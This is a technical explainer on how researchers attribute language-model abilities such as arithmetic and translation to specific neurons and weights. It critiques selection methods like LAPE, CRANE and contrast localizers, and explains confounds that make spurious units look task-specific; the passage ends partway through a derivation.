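# Attributing a language model's abilities to its weights, and telling a real role from a spurious correlation

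## What it means to say that a weight does a task

A language model is a computer program that takes in text and calculates how likely each possible next token is. A token is a word, part of a word, digit or punctuation mark. The program can finish a sum, translate a sentence or write a letter by repeatedly adding a likely token to the text and running again. Its calculations depend on its parameters, or weights, which are numbers that are adjusted during training and fixed afterwards. A large model has billions of them. Engineers don't assign tasks to individual weights, so researchers have to work out after training which weights carry out a given task, such as two-digit addition or translation from French.

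Researchers have practical reasons to look for the weights that do a task. If they could find the weights behind an outdated fact, they could correct it without retraining the model. They could also remove a dangerous ability by finding the weights behind it, and an auditor could inspect those weights to check what the model can do. All of these efforts go wrong if the weights only appear to belong to the task. Arithmetic problems are full of digits, so a weight that responds to digits in any context will look like an arithmetic weight, even if the model adds just as well without it.

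### Weights, neurons and heads

Most current language models are transformers. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual design. Each token becomes a vector (a list of numbers) that passes through a stack of layers. Each layer calculates something from the vector and adds the result to it. Researchers call the running total the residual stream. After the last layer, the model converts the total at the final token into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The numbers the model computes along the way are called activations. They change with the input, while the weights stay the same.

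The weights are arranged in matrices, which are tables of numbers that turn one vector into another by multiplication. A layer has two blocks. The attention block moves information between tokens. Each of its attention heads has two matrices that determine how much to take from each earlier token, and two more that determine what to take and what to write into the residual stream. The feed-forward block, or MLP, then processes each token position separately. One matrix reads from the residual stream, a simple non-linear function transforms the results, and a second matrix writes back. A neuron is one of the values between these two matrices, and it "fires" on an input if that value is far from zero.

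Ferrando and colleagues write the output of the feed-forward block as a sum over its neurons:

$$\text{FFN}(x) = n_1 w_1 + n_2 w_2 + n_3 w_3 + \dots$$

Here $n_1$ is the activation of the first neuron and $w_1$ is its outgoing weights, the row of the second matrix that belongs to it. Holding $n_2$ at zero removes the term $n_2 w_2$, and so does setting every number in $w_2$ to zero, so switching off a neuron is equivalent to deleting its outgoing weights. Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026) rely on this equivalence in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, both for neurons and for attention heads, whose output they zero just before the matrix that writes it back.

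A finding about a neuron is a finding about a group of weights, often a large one. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) studies addition in Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model whose neurons have two incoming weight vectors instead of one. The paper defines a neuron as those two vectors plus the outgoing one. Each vector has 4,096 numbers, so saying that a neuron adds is a claim about roughly 12,000 weights.

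The equivalence holds only if the neuron is set to zero at every token, because a weight is used at every position in the text. Switching the neuron off only at the last token is a milder intervention. The equivalence also fails for ablations (removals) that use an average value instead of zero. Even a clean result is weaker evidence about the weights than it might seem. *Weight Patching* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that a unit can look critical because it collects or amplifies a signal produced by weights earlier in the model. Deleting the unit then breaks the task, even though the ability mostly lies elsewhere.

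### Five things the claim can mean

A researcher who writes that a neuron "does" addition may mean any of five relations between the neuron and the task, and some take much more work to establish than others.

Selectivity is how much more a unit responds to one kind of input than to another. It is the easiest to measure because it only requires observing the unit's responses.

An importance score estimates how much a unit matters for a task without removing the unit. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* (Shilov, Fel and colleagues, 2026) multiplies a neuron's activation by the rate at which the log-probability of the predicted token changes with that activation. This product predicts the effect of removing the neuron, but the prediction can be wrong.

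Necessity means that the task fails when the unit is gone. Some loss is likely whatever one removes, so Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, subtract the damage from a random set of the same size and the same mix of parts:

$$\text{necessity} = \frac{\text{accuracy after random removal} - \text{accuracy after removing the set}}{\text{accuracy of the intact model}}$$

If a model gets 90% of sums right, 87% after the random removal and 27% after the chosen set is removed, the set's necessity is (87 − 27)/90, or 0.67.

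Sufficiency means that a unit, or more often a set of units, lets the model do the task when the rest is missing or corrupted. Researchers use the word for two rather different experiments. Shilov and colleagues switch off nearly all the other MLP neurons in the same layers and check that the prediction survives. Elhelo and colleagues leave the model intact and corrupt the prompt, replacing "France" with a placeholder in a question about its capital. They then restore the chosen units' activations from a run on the original prompt and check whether the model answers "Paris" again.

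Specificity means that removing the set harms the task but barely harms other tasks. Elhelo and colleagues looked for sets of neurons and heads that a model uses to answer questions about one fact in one format, for example a country's official language in open questions but not in multiple choice. In their main example, on the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo-2, removing such a set cut accuracy on that fact in that format by 29% to 89%. Accuracy fell by at most 8% on the same fact in other formats and on other facts in the same format.

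Most people who hear that a neuron "does addition" probably imagine specificity, while the evidence on offer is often one of the other four.

### Three invented neurons

Suppose a model contains neurons D, S and G. D fires on any digit, S fires only when the text calls for a sum, and G fires on every input. The table shows how often each neuron fires on three kinds of text, and how much removing that neuron lowers the model's accuracy on each kind, in percentage points.

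| Neuron | Fires: sums | Fires: dates | Fires: prose | Loss: sums | Loss: dates | Loss: prose |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D (digits) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 40 | 0 |
| S (sums) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| G (general) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 60 | 60 | 60 |

A researcher who compares firing on sums with firing on prose gets a difference of 1 for both neuron D and neuron S, and picks both with equal confidence, although D has no part in adding. Comparing sums with dates rules out D, which fires on both, and correctly leaves only S. But this comparison would also select a neuron that fired on plus signs.

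Another researcher ignores firing rates and ranks the neurons by the loss on sums. D now falls to the bottom, but S and G tie at 60. A perfectly accurate importance score for sums would also tie them, because it estimates that same loss. We need the losses on dates and prose to distinguish S from G. S is necessary for sums and specific to them, but not sufficient. If we kept only S, G would be gone and the model would fail at sums.

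Requiring sufficiency doesn't rule out G either. If a set of neurons is sufficient for addition, the same set plus a thousand others is normally sufficient too, and the whole model is sufficient for everything it can do. *Bigram Subnetworks* (2025) therefore treats minimality, the absence of extraneous parameters, as a separate condition that neither necessity nor sufficiency guarantees. But minimality wouldn't rule out G, because addition does need it.

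### The same patterns in real models

Neurons like G exist. Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, searched 21 models for the smallest set of neurons whose removal destroys the model's ability to use language. In a 70-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, three neurons were enough. Asked for the capital of France, the model gave "Paris" a probability of 0.74 with the first neuron masked, 0.46 with two masked, and 0.000005 with all three masked. An experimenter who tested only arithmetic would have mistaken these three for arithmetic neurons.

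That case is extreme, but Li and Subramani found that a milder version is the rule for large units. For each of six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic and school science questions, they identified the attention heads and whole MLP blocks that mattered in at least half of the examples. For most tasks, removing this set hurt performance more than removing a random set. They then tested each task with the other tasks' sets removed. With one of their two scoring methods, a task lost on average only 0.7 percentage points more when they removed its own set than when they removed another task's. With individual neurons as the units, the gap was 29.4 points. So removing a set can hurt a task more than removing a random set does, even if the set is barely specific to that task, and how specific it looks depends heavily on the size of the units.

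Real models also show a difference between activity and usefulness like the one in D. *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) compares the neurons that fire most strongly for Chinese or English with those that a gradient-based score ranks as most important for that language, and finds that the two rankings differ. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) describes units with a readable grammatical function, such as telling function words from content words. Removing any one of them changes the next-token predictions by less than 0.001 nats, a negligible amount.

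The explanation offered there for that second result is redundancy. Many units carry the same feature, and the others compensate when one is missing. In the invented example, D is useless for sums by stipulation, but in a real model a loss of zero could also mean that D contributes to sums but has a backup.

A group of neurons can pass tests for doing a task that no member would pass alone. For example, Shilov and colleagues found six neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that make the model follow the article "an" with a word that starts with a vowel. Removing any one of the six does almost no damage. Removing all six shifts the predictions by a median of 4.99 in Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ and is zero when they are the same. Removing six random neurons barely shifts the predictions. When the researchers keep the six, along with four neurons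 that are active on nearly everything, and switch off the other 86,000 or so in the same layers, the divergence is only 0.053.

For some abilities, it may not make sense to score neurons individually, because the question of which neuron is responsible can lack a stable answer. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) reports ranking neurons by their effect on reasoning, separately on two halves of the data. Agreement between the two rankings, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.059 for single neurons and 0.781 for groups of 100. In 90% of these groups, the effect of removing all 100 neurons together had the opposite sign from the sum of their separate effects. The six "an" neurons show that a group does not always need to be that large.

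### Why the wrong weights look right

The type of text determines both which tokens appear and which task the model has to perform. An arithmetic exercise contains digits and requires addition, while a page of a novel usually does neither. D responds to the digits, so its activity rises and falls with the need to add across texts, although D contributes nothing to the adding. Statisticians call a variable like the digits a confound.

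More data of the same kind will not help, because the correlation is real and will appear in every new sample of sums and prose. The researcher has to break the correlation. One way is to use texts that contain digits without addition, such as dates, or addition without digits, such as sums written in words. The two-by-two design does this systematically. The other way is to hold D at zero for every text and check whether the model gets worse at sums. This intervention can rule out D but not G, so the researcher also has to test its effect on other tasks.

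A neuron that tracks a surface property may still play a real role in a task. A model cannot add two numbers without first detecting the digits, so a neuron that fires on digits may well be an early step in the addition, though we cannot tell from its firing pattern alone.

Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, which covers 46 tasks in language and in formal, physical and social reasoning. They note that tasks within a domain share vocabulary: physical problems mention objects and materials, social ones people and feelings. A model that only detected these words might show the same grouping of neurons. They therefore scored neurons on pairs of nearly identical prompts with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16, and then intervened on the top 0.1% for each task. Accuracy fell by an average of 25.9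 points on other tasks in the same domain and 2.5 points on tasks in other domains. They also scored neurons in GPT-2, an old and much smaller model that represents the meanings of the words but cannot solve the reasoning problems. Its neurons showed the split between language and reasoning, but not the finer division among kinds of reasoning. This comparison is not decisive, because GPT-2 differs from the larger models in many other ways. Together with the interventions, though, it makes vocabulary an unlikely explanation for the whole pattern.

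### One weight, several tasks

Perfect specificity may be unattainable, because a single weight can have several real roles. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed how this happens in very small networks. They trained a network to represent five input features in only two dimensions. When all the features were present most of the time, the network represented only the two most important, each in its own dimension. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it represented four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon.

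The five directions overlap, so one feature slightly disturbs the others, but features that are rarely present rarely collide. A space of $n$ dimensions has only $n$ directions at exact right angles to one another, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with $n$, so larger spaces have room for far more features. This packing is called superposition. Elhage and colleagues caution that it is unclear how far their toy results carry over to real networks, but superposition would explain why so many neurons in language models respond to unrelated things. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that may fire for city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names. Its outgoing weights would serve all four, so deleting them to target date formats would also damage the other three.

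Weights can also serve several tasks because the tasks need the same operation. Feucht and colleagues found 28 neurons in one layer of Llama-3.1-8B that carry out addition. Without them, accuracy on sums drops from 95% to 24%; with them and no other MLP neurons in that layer, it is still 86%. The model uses the same neurons to work out what month comes six months after August, and to answer similar questions about weekdays and hours. If the task is written sums, the 28 neurons are necessary and sufficient within their layer, but not specific. Someone who counts the month question as addition in different words would call them quite specific. This difference matters for editing, because deleting "arithmetic" here would also damage the model's ability to answer the calendar questions.

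## Picking out neurons by when they fire

To measure selectivity, researchers run the model on different kinds of text and record which neurons fire on each kind. The result depends on the choice of texts, as with the invented neurons D and S. Much of this work concerns languages, because researchers can easily collect text in French or Japanese and tell when a model can no longer use French.

### Language activation probability entropy

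Tang, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Language-Specific Neurons*, introduced a method that many later papers use, language activation probability entropy (LAPE). They fed a model 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text in each language and counted a neuron as firing whenever its activation was above zero. The firing rate of neuron $j$ in language $k$ is the fraction of tokens on which it fires:

$$p_j^k = P(a_j > 0 \mid \text{language } k)$$

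They then divide each rate by the sum of the neuron's rates over all languages, which gives shares that add up to 1, and take the entropy of the shares:

$$q_j^k = \frac{p_j^k}{\sum_{m} p_j^{m}}, \qquad \text{LAPE}_j = -\sum_k q_j^k \log q_j^k$$

Entropy is zero when one language's share is 1 and highest when all the shares are equal. Suppose a neuron fires on 40% of French tokens, 5% of English tokens and 5% of Chinese tokens. The rates add up to 0.50, so the shares are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. The entropy is −(0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.1 ln 0.1 + 0.1 ln 0.1), or 0.64 nats, against ln 3 = 1.10 nats for a neuron that fires equally often in all three languages. The low entropy makes the neuron a candidate French neuron.

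The shares don't show how often a neuron fires. One that fires on only 0.4% of French tokens and 0.05% of the others has the same entropy as the neuron in the example. Tang and colleagues therefore also require a neuron's firing rate in at least one language to exceed the 95th percentile of all firing rates in the model. In the 70-billion-parameter version of Meta's LLaMA-2, that threshold was 0.515, so the neuron in the example, at 0.40, would not have qualified. Of the neurons that remain, they keep those with the lowest entropy, up to 1% of all the neurons in the model.

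Both cut-offs are conventions. *Language Arithmetics* (2025) varies the proportion of neurons kept between 1% and 5%. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025), which applies LAPE to programming languages, warns that the method is "highly dependent on hyperparameter thresholds". Researchers who always take the lowest 1% will get a list of "language-specific" neurons from any model, even one in which no neuron is very specific.

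The name "language-specific" is also too strong. A neuron that fires in both Chinese and Japanese can have low entropy, and *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) notes that LAPE then counts it as specific to both. *Multilingual Language Models Encode Script Over Linguistic Structure* (2026) uses the more careful label "language-associated", and its title mentions an obvious confound, the writing system.

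### Switching the selected neurons off

In the 70-billion-parameter model, LAPE selected about 23,000 of 2.29 million neurons. It assigned only 836 to English but between 4,980 and 6,154 to each of six other languages, with some neurons counted for several languages. Tang and colleagues tested the selected neurons by setting those for one language to zero and measuring perplexity, which is higher the worse a model predicts the next token. Perplexity rose mostly for the language whose neurons they had zeroed. None of the four alternatives they compared with LAPE, including random selection, showed such a clean pattern.

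The results were less clear for the answers the model wrote. GPT-4 graded its answers to translated questions from 1 to 10. Removing the Chinese neurons lowered the average score for Chinese from 4.30 to 2.46, while no other language lost more than 0.63. Removing a random set left Chinese at 4.18. But removing three of the six sets lowered another language's score more than that of the set's own language. Removing the Spanish neurons lowered French by 1.62 points and Spanish by 1.50. Removing the Vietnamese neurons lowered Vietnamese by 0.96, French by 1.00 and Spanish by 1.02, and removing the Japanese neurons lowered Japanese by 1.02 and Chinese by 1.09.

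One example suggests that even the Chinese neurons have a narrower role than processing Chinese in general. When asked in Simplified Chinese to describe the view from Mount Everest, the damaged model wrote in a mixture of Traditional Chinese characters and English. It could still follow the prompt and answer as a climber on the summit, but, at least in this answer, it had lost the ability to keep writing in Simplified characters.

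Language models sometimes reply in English to a question in another language. Tang and colleagues also tested whether they could correct this by raising the activations of the intended language's neurons to their usual level for that language. The share of Indonesian questions that the model answered in Indonesian rose from 0.40 to 0.99, while the quality of the Indonesian answers hardly changed (4.16 before, 4.28 after). So these neurons affect which language the model answers in, but this doesn't show that they store its knowledge of Indonesian.

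### CRANE and its specificity score

Le and Li (2026), in *CRANE*, argue that LAPE mistakes a neuron's preference for a language for a role in processing it. Their own method starts from the model's output score and splits it among the neurons of each earlier layer according to how much each contributed, keeping the total constant. This gives every neuron a relevance value on every input. They then select neurons whose relevance in one language has high kurtosis, a statistic that is large when most values lie close together and a few are extreme:

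$$\text{kurtosis}(R) = \frac{E[(R-\mu)^4]}{\sigma^4}$$

Here $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the neuron's relevance values. Kurtosis is a slightly odd choice, because it isn't high for a neuron that contributes a large, steady amount to every Vietnamese answer.

To compare the methods, Le and Li switched off the same number of neurons in the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 each time, chosen in turn by CRANE, by LAPE and at random. They scored each set with a measure called LangSpec-F1. Let $\Delta_{\text{target}}$ be the drop in accuracy on the target language, $\Delta_{\text{other}}$ the largest drop on any other language, and $S_{\text{target}}$ the original accuracy on the target. Any improvement counts as a drop of zero.

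$$\text{precision} = \frac{\Delta_{\text{target}}}{\Delta_{\text{target}} + \Delta_{\text{other}}}, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\Delta_{\text{target}}}{S_{\text{target}}}$$

$$\text{LangSpec-F1} = \frac{2 \cdot \text{precision} \cdot \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

The table gives accuracy in percent after each removal. A random set labelled "Chinese" has the same number of neurons as the Chinese set, but chosen at random.

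| Neurons switched off | English test | Chinese test | Vietnamese test | LangSpec-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.8 | 34.7 | 37.2 | – |
| LAPE, English | 45.8 | 33.5 | 37.1 | 0.00 |
| LAPE, Chinese | 45.9 | 34.1 | 37.8 | 0.03 |
| LAPE, Vietnamese | 45.5 | 33.8 | 38.3 | 0.00 |
| CRANE, English | 34.8 | 28.0 | 28.1 | 0.33 |
| CRANE, Chinese | 43.7 | 33.1 | 33.4 | 0.08 |
| CRANE, Vietnamese | 35.2 | 28.2 | 22.3 | 0.47 |
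| Random, English | 42.5 | 31.8 | 36.8 | 0.13 |
| Random, Chinese | 43.8 | 31.7 | 36.0 | 0.15 |
| Random, Vietnamese | 44.9 | 32.7 | 36.0 | 0.06 |

Removing the neurons LAPE picked for Vietnamese made the model slightly better at Vietnamese, and all three LAPE sets scored below all three random sets. A plausible reason is that a random draw includes some neurons that every language needs, while LAPE selects against those neurons.

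CRANE's best result doesn't hold up well either. Removing the neurons it selected for Vietnamese lowers Vietnamese accuracy from 37.2% to 22.3%, a drop of 14.9 points, and English accuracy by 10.6 points. That gives a precision of 14.9/(14.9 + 10.6) = 0.58, a recall of 14.9/37.2 = 0.40, and a score of 0.47, as reported. But the Vietnamese test has four answer options, so guessing scores 25%. The intact model was only 12 points above guessing, and the removal took away all of that margin. The English and Chinese tests also have four options, and English lost about half of its margin over guessing and Chinese about two thirds, so these neurons matter for all three languages.

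The English set is worse. It removes about half of the model's margin over chance in English and three quarters in Vietnamese, yet still scores 0.33 because the formula uses raw accuracy and doesn't correct for guessing.

LangSpec-F1 also rewards damage that isn't specific to one language. Suppose two languages both start at 60% and removing neurons takes both down to 30%. Precision and recall are both 0.5, so the score is 0.50, higher than anything CRANE achieves in the table.

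Disabling CRANE's Chinese set lowers Chinese performance by 1.6 points and Vietnamese by 3.8, and the set's score of 0.08 is about half the random set's 0.15. These results, from Le and Li's own table, contradict their claim that CRANE scores consistently higher than LAPE and random sets across all languages and benchmarks. They report only one random result for each language, so it is hard to know how much the random scores would vary from draw to draw. In their tests of open-ended writing, one random set scored 0.44.

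The design also confounds language with type of test. Le and Li tested English with academic questions, Chinese with a different set of exam questions, and Vietnamese with reading comprehension. Neurons that helped with reading comprehension in any language would therefore look specific to Vietnamese.

### Neurons that are quiet in their own language

*Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (September 2026) repeats the LAPE test with the same questions in every language. It uses the newer Llama-3.1-8B and replaces each neuron's activation with its average over the other languages. On the reading comprehension test that Le and Li used for Vietnamese, replacing the activations of LAPE's neurons for a language lowered scores in that language by 2.75 points on average and in the other languages by 0.07. On school maths problems, the drops were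 6.96 and 0.88 points.

So LAPE's neurons do have a fairly specific role, though 2.75 points is only about an eighth of the model's margin over guessing. The flat result in CRANE probably reflects the set-up more than LAPE. LLaMA-2 was barely better than guessing in Chinese and Vietnamese, so its scores had little room to fall. Choosing among four options also requires much less command of a language than writing in it, and Tang and colleagues saw their clearest effects in predicting and writing text.

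The main finding of the September paper concerns neurons that LAPE cannot see. Its method compares the whole range of a neuron's activations in each pair of languages, including negative values, instead of counting how often they exceed zero. If $p^k(v)$ is how densely the neuron's activations in language $k$ are spread around the value $v$, the overlap between two languages is

$$S[k,k'] = \int \min\big(p^k(v),\, p^{k'}(v)\big)\, dv$$

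The overlap between a neuron's values in two languages is 1 if the neuron behaves identically in both and 0 if the values never coincide. The method selects neurons whose values in one language, or a small group of languages, overlap very little with their values in all the others.

Of the neurons this method picks out for English, 63% to 72% (depending on the model) have a negative average activation on English text. For the six other languages, the proportion is 0% to 9%. In Llama-3.1-8B, the English neurons are roughly inactive on English text, with an average activation of 0.05, but active on text in the other languages, where the average is 0.69.

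LAPE cannot find a neuron like that. With seven languages, the highest possible entropy is ln 7, or 1.95. A neuron that fires equally often in six languages and never in English has an entropy of ln 6, or 1.79, which is close to the maximum and far from the lowest 1%. LAPE found 61 English neurons in this model, and removing them had almost no effect on English. English may have seemed to need few dedicated neurons partly because LAPE selects for the wrong pattern of activity.

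It is less clear whether the model needs these quiet neurons to process English. Setting them to zero raises its prediction error on English by only 0.01 nats per token, but zero is close to their normal value in English, so this barely changes their activity. Setting them to their average in other languages raises the error by 1.47 nats. This gives the rest of the model a signal that normally accompanies text in another language, and the damage shows that the rest of the model responds to it. A control supports this, since displacing random neurons by as many standard deviations did about 1% as much harm, averaged over all seven languages. But the harm from a false signal doesn't show that the model needs these neurons for English.

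Experiments with generated text fit this reading. To switch the model from English to another language, the experimenters set the English neurons to their non-English average and the other language's neurons to that language's average. The model wrote in the intended language 75% of the time when they used the English neurons with a negative average, but 1% of the time when they used LAPE's English neurons. When they switched the model from another language into English, LAPE's neurons worked 97% of the time. Apparently some neurons help the model produce English, while others help it switch out of English.

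Counting how often neurons fire also has a technical limit. In Llama and similar models, a neuron's activation is the product of two numbers, one for each of its incoming weight vectors. LAPE uses only one of them, the gate. The outgoing weights multiply the product, which is positive about half the time in every language, so its firing rates carry almost no information. When the paper selected neurons by the product instead of the gate, LAPE lost about three quarters or more of its ability to single out a language, while comparing whole distributions lost about a third.

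### Contrasts borrowed from brain imaging

Neuroscientists have long had the same problem with brains, and one of their standard tools is the contrast localizer. They scan people under two conditions, one that engages the ability of interest and a control that resembles it but leaves that ability idle. The regions that respond more in the first condition are candidates. For language, the usual contrast is between sentences and lists of made-up words. Applied to a language model in its simplest form, the score of unit $j$ is a difference of averages:

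$$c_j = \bar{a}_j(\text{sentences}) - \bar{a}_j(\text{non-words})$$

How useful a localizer is depends on its control. Non-words look like words and fill the same positions, so a unit that responds only to letters or spaces should respond about equally to both, and the comparison should exclude it. The comparison will still pick out units that respond to grammar, to meaning or just to familiar words.

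AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues (2025), in *The LLM Language Network*, applied this method to 18 language models. They selected the units that best distinguished sentences from non-words, and removing those units made the models significantly worse at language tasks. This supports selecting units by activity, and the removal provides a causal test, which LAPE scores alone do not.

They also tried localizers for two other brain systems. One supports theory of mind, the ability to reason about what other people believe or feel. The other, the multiple-demand network, is active in many kinds of difficult tasks, including mathematics. *New preprint* (2025), an announcement from EPFL, the Swiss university where some of the researchers work, reports that all three systems were found. However, Han and colleagues describe the results on reasoning as mixed.

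### When the least active units matter more

Two researchers from that project then took part in a larger test of the reasoning localizers. Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) tested 11 language models and 5 models that also process images, with 3 to 90 billion parameters, in *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks*.

For theory of mind, they contrasted 10 false-belief stories, in which someone believes something that is no longer true, with 10 false-photograph stories, in which a photograph shows a scene that has since changed. Both kinds require the reader to distinguish an outdated representation from reality, but only the false-belief stories involve a mind, so the photograph stories are a careful control. For mathematics, they contrasted hard sums with easy ones. Their units were the numbers each layer outputs, not the neurons inside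 the MLP block.

They then set 1% of the units to zero, choosing the most active ones (top), the least active ones (bottom), or a random 1%, with 15 random draws per model. If the localizer works, removing the top units should do the most damage. But removing them did not cause a significantly larger loss than the controls on any of the six benchmarks. On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, removing the bottom units caused a significantly larger loss than removing either the top or the random ones.

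They also checked specificity by testing theory of mind after removing the top mathematics units. On all three theory-of-mind benchmarks, this lowered performance more than removing the top theory-of-mind units.

Jamaa and colleagues mainly blame the narrow stimulus sets. The mathematics localizer contained only addition and subtraction, while the benchmarks include algebra, geometry and statistics. They suggest adding multiplication, division, logic puzzles and memory tasks, and using a wider range of stories for theory of mind. They also wonder whether layer outputs are too coarse to reveal the relevant units, which may lie inside the layers.

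The first explanation is plausible, especially given the number of units. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the models they tested, has 32 layers that each output 4,096 numbers, which makes 131,072 units. Among that many, quite a few will separate 10 stories from 10 others by luck. The puzzling result for the bottom units may also have a simple explanation. If "least active" means the lowest value rather than the value closest to zero, some of these units are strongly negative, and setting them to zero is a large change. Like the quiet English neurons, they would look inactive only if activity meant having a positive value.

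Despite this failure, models may have units that play a role in social reasoning. Han and colleagues selected MLP neurons by their estimated effect on the answer. Removing the neurons for one social task lowered accuracy by 7.9 points on other social tasks and by 2.0 on tasks outside the domain. For formal reasoning, which includes arithmetic, the losses were 32.0 and 3.0. The comparison with the localizer studies is rough because the models and units differed, but it suggests that the main weakness of those studies is that they chose units by activity.

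### When selectivity does predict what a removal will break

Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detachable*, ran one procedure on two kinds of categories and got opposite results. They measured each neuron's average absolute activation on four academic subject areas, and separately on English, Spanish, Chinese and program code. A neuron's share for a category is its average there divided by the sum of its four averages, so a neuron with no preference has a share of 0.25 for each category. They used three models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters and left out the most active 0.1% of neurons overall, because removing those harms performance in every category.

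None of the 939,008 neurons in the three models had a share above 0.60 for an academic subject. A simple classifier could still identify a question's subject from the models' activations with over 85% accuracy. Removing the 2% of neurons that leaned most towards a subject harmed performance on that subject at most 2.4 times as much as on the others on average. The researchers call this flat, which is a little strong, but the difference is much smaller than we would expect if the models had a separate set of neurons for a subject such as biology.

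For languages and code, between 0.65% and 1.14% of neurons had a share above 0.60. Averaged over the four categories, removing the top 2% of neurons for a category raised the prediction error on that category by 1.82 to 3.37 nats per token more than a random removal did. The error on the other categories hardly changed. In the most extreme case, Mistral-7B's error rose by 8.58 nats per token on Chinese text and by 0.013 on English. With a rise of 8.58 nats, the probability of the correct next token typically falls by a factor of about 5,000.

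This is strong evidence that selection by activity can find neurons with a role, because the neurons were chosen by average activity alone and removing them did highly specific damage. Armstrong and colleagues attribute the difference between subjects and languages to the training data. Chinese and English text use mostly different tokens, so training can adjust separate neurons for each, whereas questions about biology and physics share most of their words.

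If they are right, the result is weaker evidence that the model needs these neurons to understand a language. Selective neurons appeared where the categories differ in their tokens, but not where the tokens are largely the same. The Spanish and Chinese neurons are concentrated in the last layers, where the model selects its next token, and damage is measured by how well the model predicts tokens in that language. A set of neurons that only made Chinese characters more likely would pass this test, whether or not the model needed it to understand Chinese. That would also fit the case of the damaged model that understood its question about Mount Everest but could no longer answer in Simplified characters.

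The code neurons' label fits them badly, because removing them also lowers accuracy on maths problems written in ordinary English. Armstrong and colleagues gave three models 150 such problems at school level. Compared with removing random neurons, removing the English neurons lowered accuracy by 2 and 13 points in two models and didn't lower it in the third, while removing the code neurons lowered it by 16 to 24 points in all three. The exact figures are uncertain, because the researchers used only one random set per model, and in the smallest model removing that set raised accuracy from 30.7% to 36.0%. But with 150 problems, chance alone is unlikely to produce a gap of 16 points or more in all three models. A researcher who had looked only at firing patterns on the four kinds of text would have classed these neurons as programming-related and never tested them on maths.

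## What arithmetic and translation texts carry besides the task

Armstrong and colleagues' code neurons got their label because they fired on program code. But code differs from ordinary prose in many ways. It has brackets, numbers and indentation, and each line has to fit logically with the lines before it. The neurons could be responding to any of these properties. Arithmetic and translation texts also have properties besides the task itself. The table lists those that usually accompany each task, the kind of unit that each property can make look task-specific, and texts that would expose the mistake.

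| Task | What comes with it | Unit that looks like part of the task | Texts that would expose the mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Digits | A neuron that fires on any digit | Dates, prices, phone numbers |
| Arithmetic | Operator signs | A neuron that fires on "+" or "=" | Expressions to copy out |
| Arithmetic | A number as the answer | A neuron that makes number tokens more likely | Questions whose answer is a number in the prompt |
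| Arithmetic | Worked steps | A neuron that fires on "so" and "therefore" | Step-by-step arguments without numbers |
| Arithmetic | Length | A neuron that fires late in long prompts | Other prompts of the same length |
| Arithmetic | Difficulty | A neuron that fires when the model is unsure | Equally hard questions on other subjects |
| Translation | Source language | A neuron that fires on English text | The same English text, to summarise in English |
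| Translation | Target language | A neuron that makes French words more likely | French text to repeat or summarise |
| Translation | Instruction words | A neuron that fires on "translate" | Prompts that mention translating but ask for something else |
| Translation | Names to copy | An attention head that copies earlier tokens | Lists of names to repeat |

Removing one of these confounds often introduces another. Jamaa and colleagues compared hard sums with easy ones, which keeps digits and operators in both conditions but adds a difference in difficulty and usually in length. Multiple-choice tests replace the numeric answer with a letter, and some attention heads process these letters whatever the subject.

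The way a model splits numbers into tokens also matters. Llama-3 models have a single token for every whole number up to 999, so after "347 + 231 =" they have to produce 578 as one token. Google's Gemma 2 writes one digit per token and at first needs only the 5. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) argues that the two kinds of model learn fundamentally different tasks. In Gemma 2 9B, neurons sensitive to the hundreds digit made up 70% to 90% of each layer on average, and no neuron was sensitive to the units digit. Presumably the model adds the units two tokens later, when it has to write the 8. A researcher who looked only at the token after the equals sign could wrongly conclude that the model has no neurons for adding units.

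For translation, the target language is probably the easiest property to mistake for the task. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) ranks neurons by how well they separate one language from others. Several score a perfect 1.0, including one whose description begins "presence of Arabic tokens". If the only Arabic in a dataset came from translations, this neuron would also perfectly separate translation from every other task, although LAPE would classify it as an Arabic neuron.

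### Which of two properties wins

An experiment with Qwen3-1.7B, a small model from Alibaba, tested what a model learns when two properties always occur together. The experimenters trained it to label passages X or Y, without explaining the labels. Every X passage was program code with Spanish text, and every Y passage was English prose. They then tested the model on the two missing combinations, Spanish prose and code with English text. The model sorted them by language, labeling the Spanish prose X and the code with English text Y.

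They repeated this with hundreds of pairs drawn from 37 properties, and also with linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read the model's activations. For probes, a short calculation shows which property should win. Let $a$ be the average difference in activations between Spanish and English passages, and $b$ the difference between code and prose. Suppose the two simply add up. A probe that learns from Spanish code and English prose points roughly along the difference between those two groups, which is $a + b$. Spanish prose lies at $(a - b)/2$ from the overall average, so its score is

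$$\frac{a-b}{2}\cdot(a+b) = \frac{|a|^2-|b|^2}{2}$$

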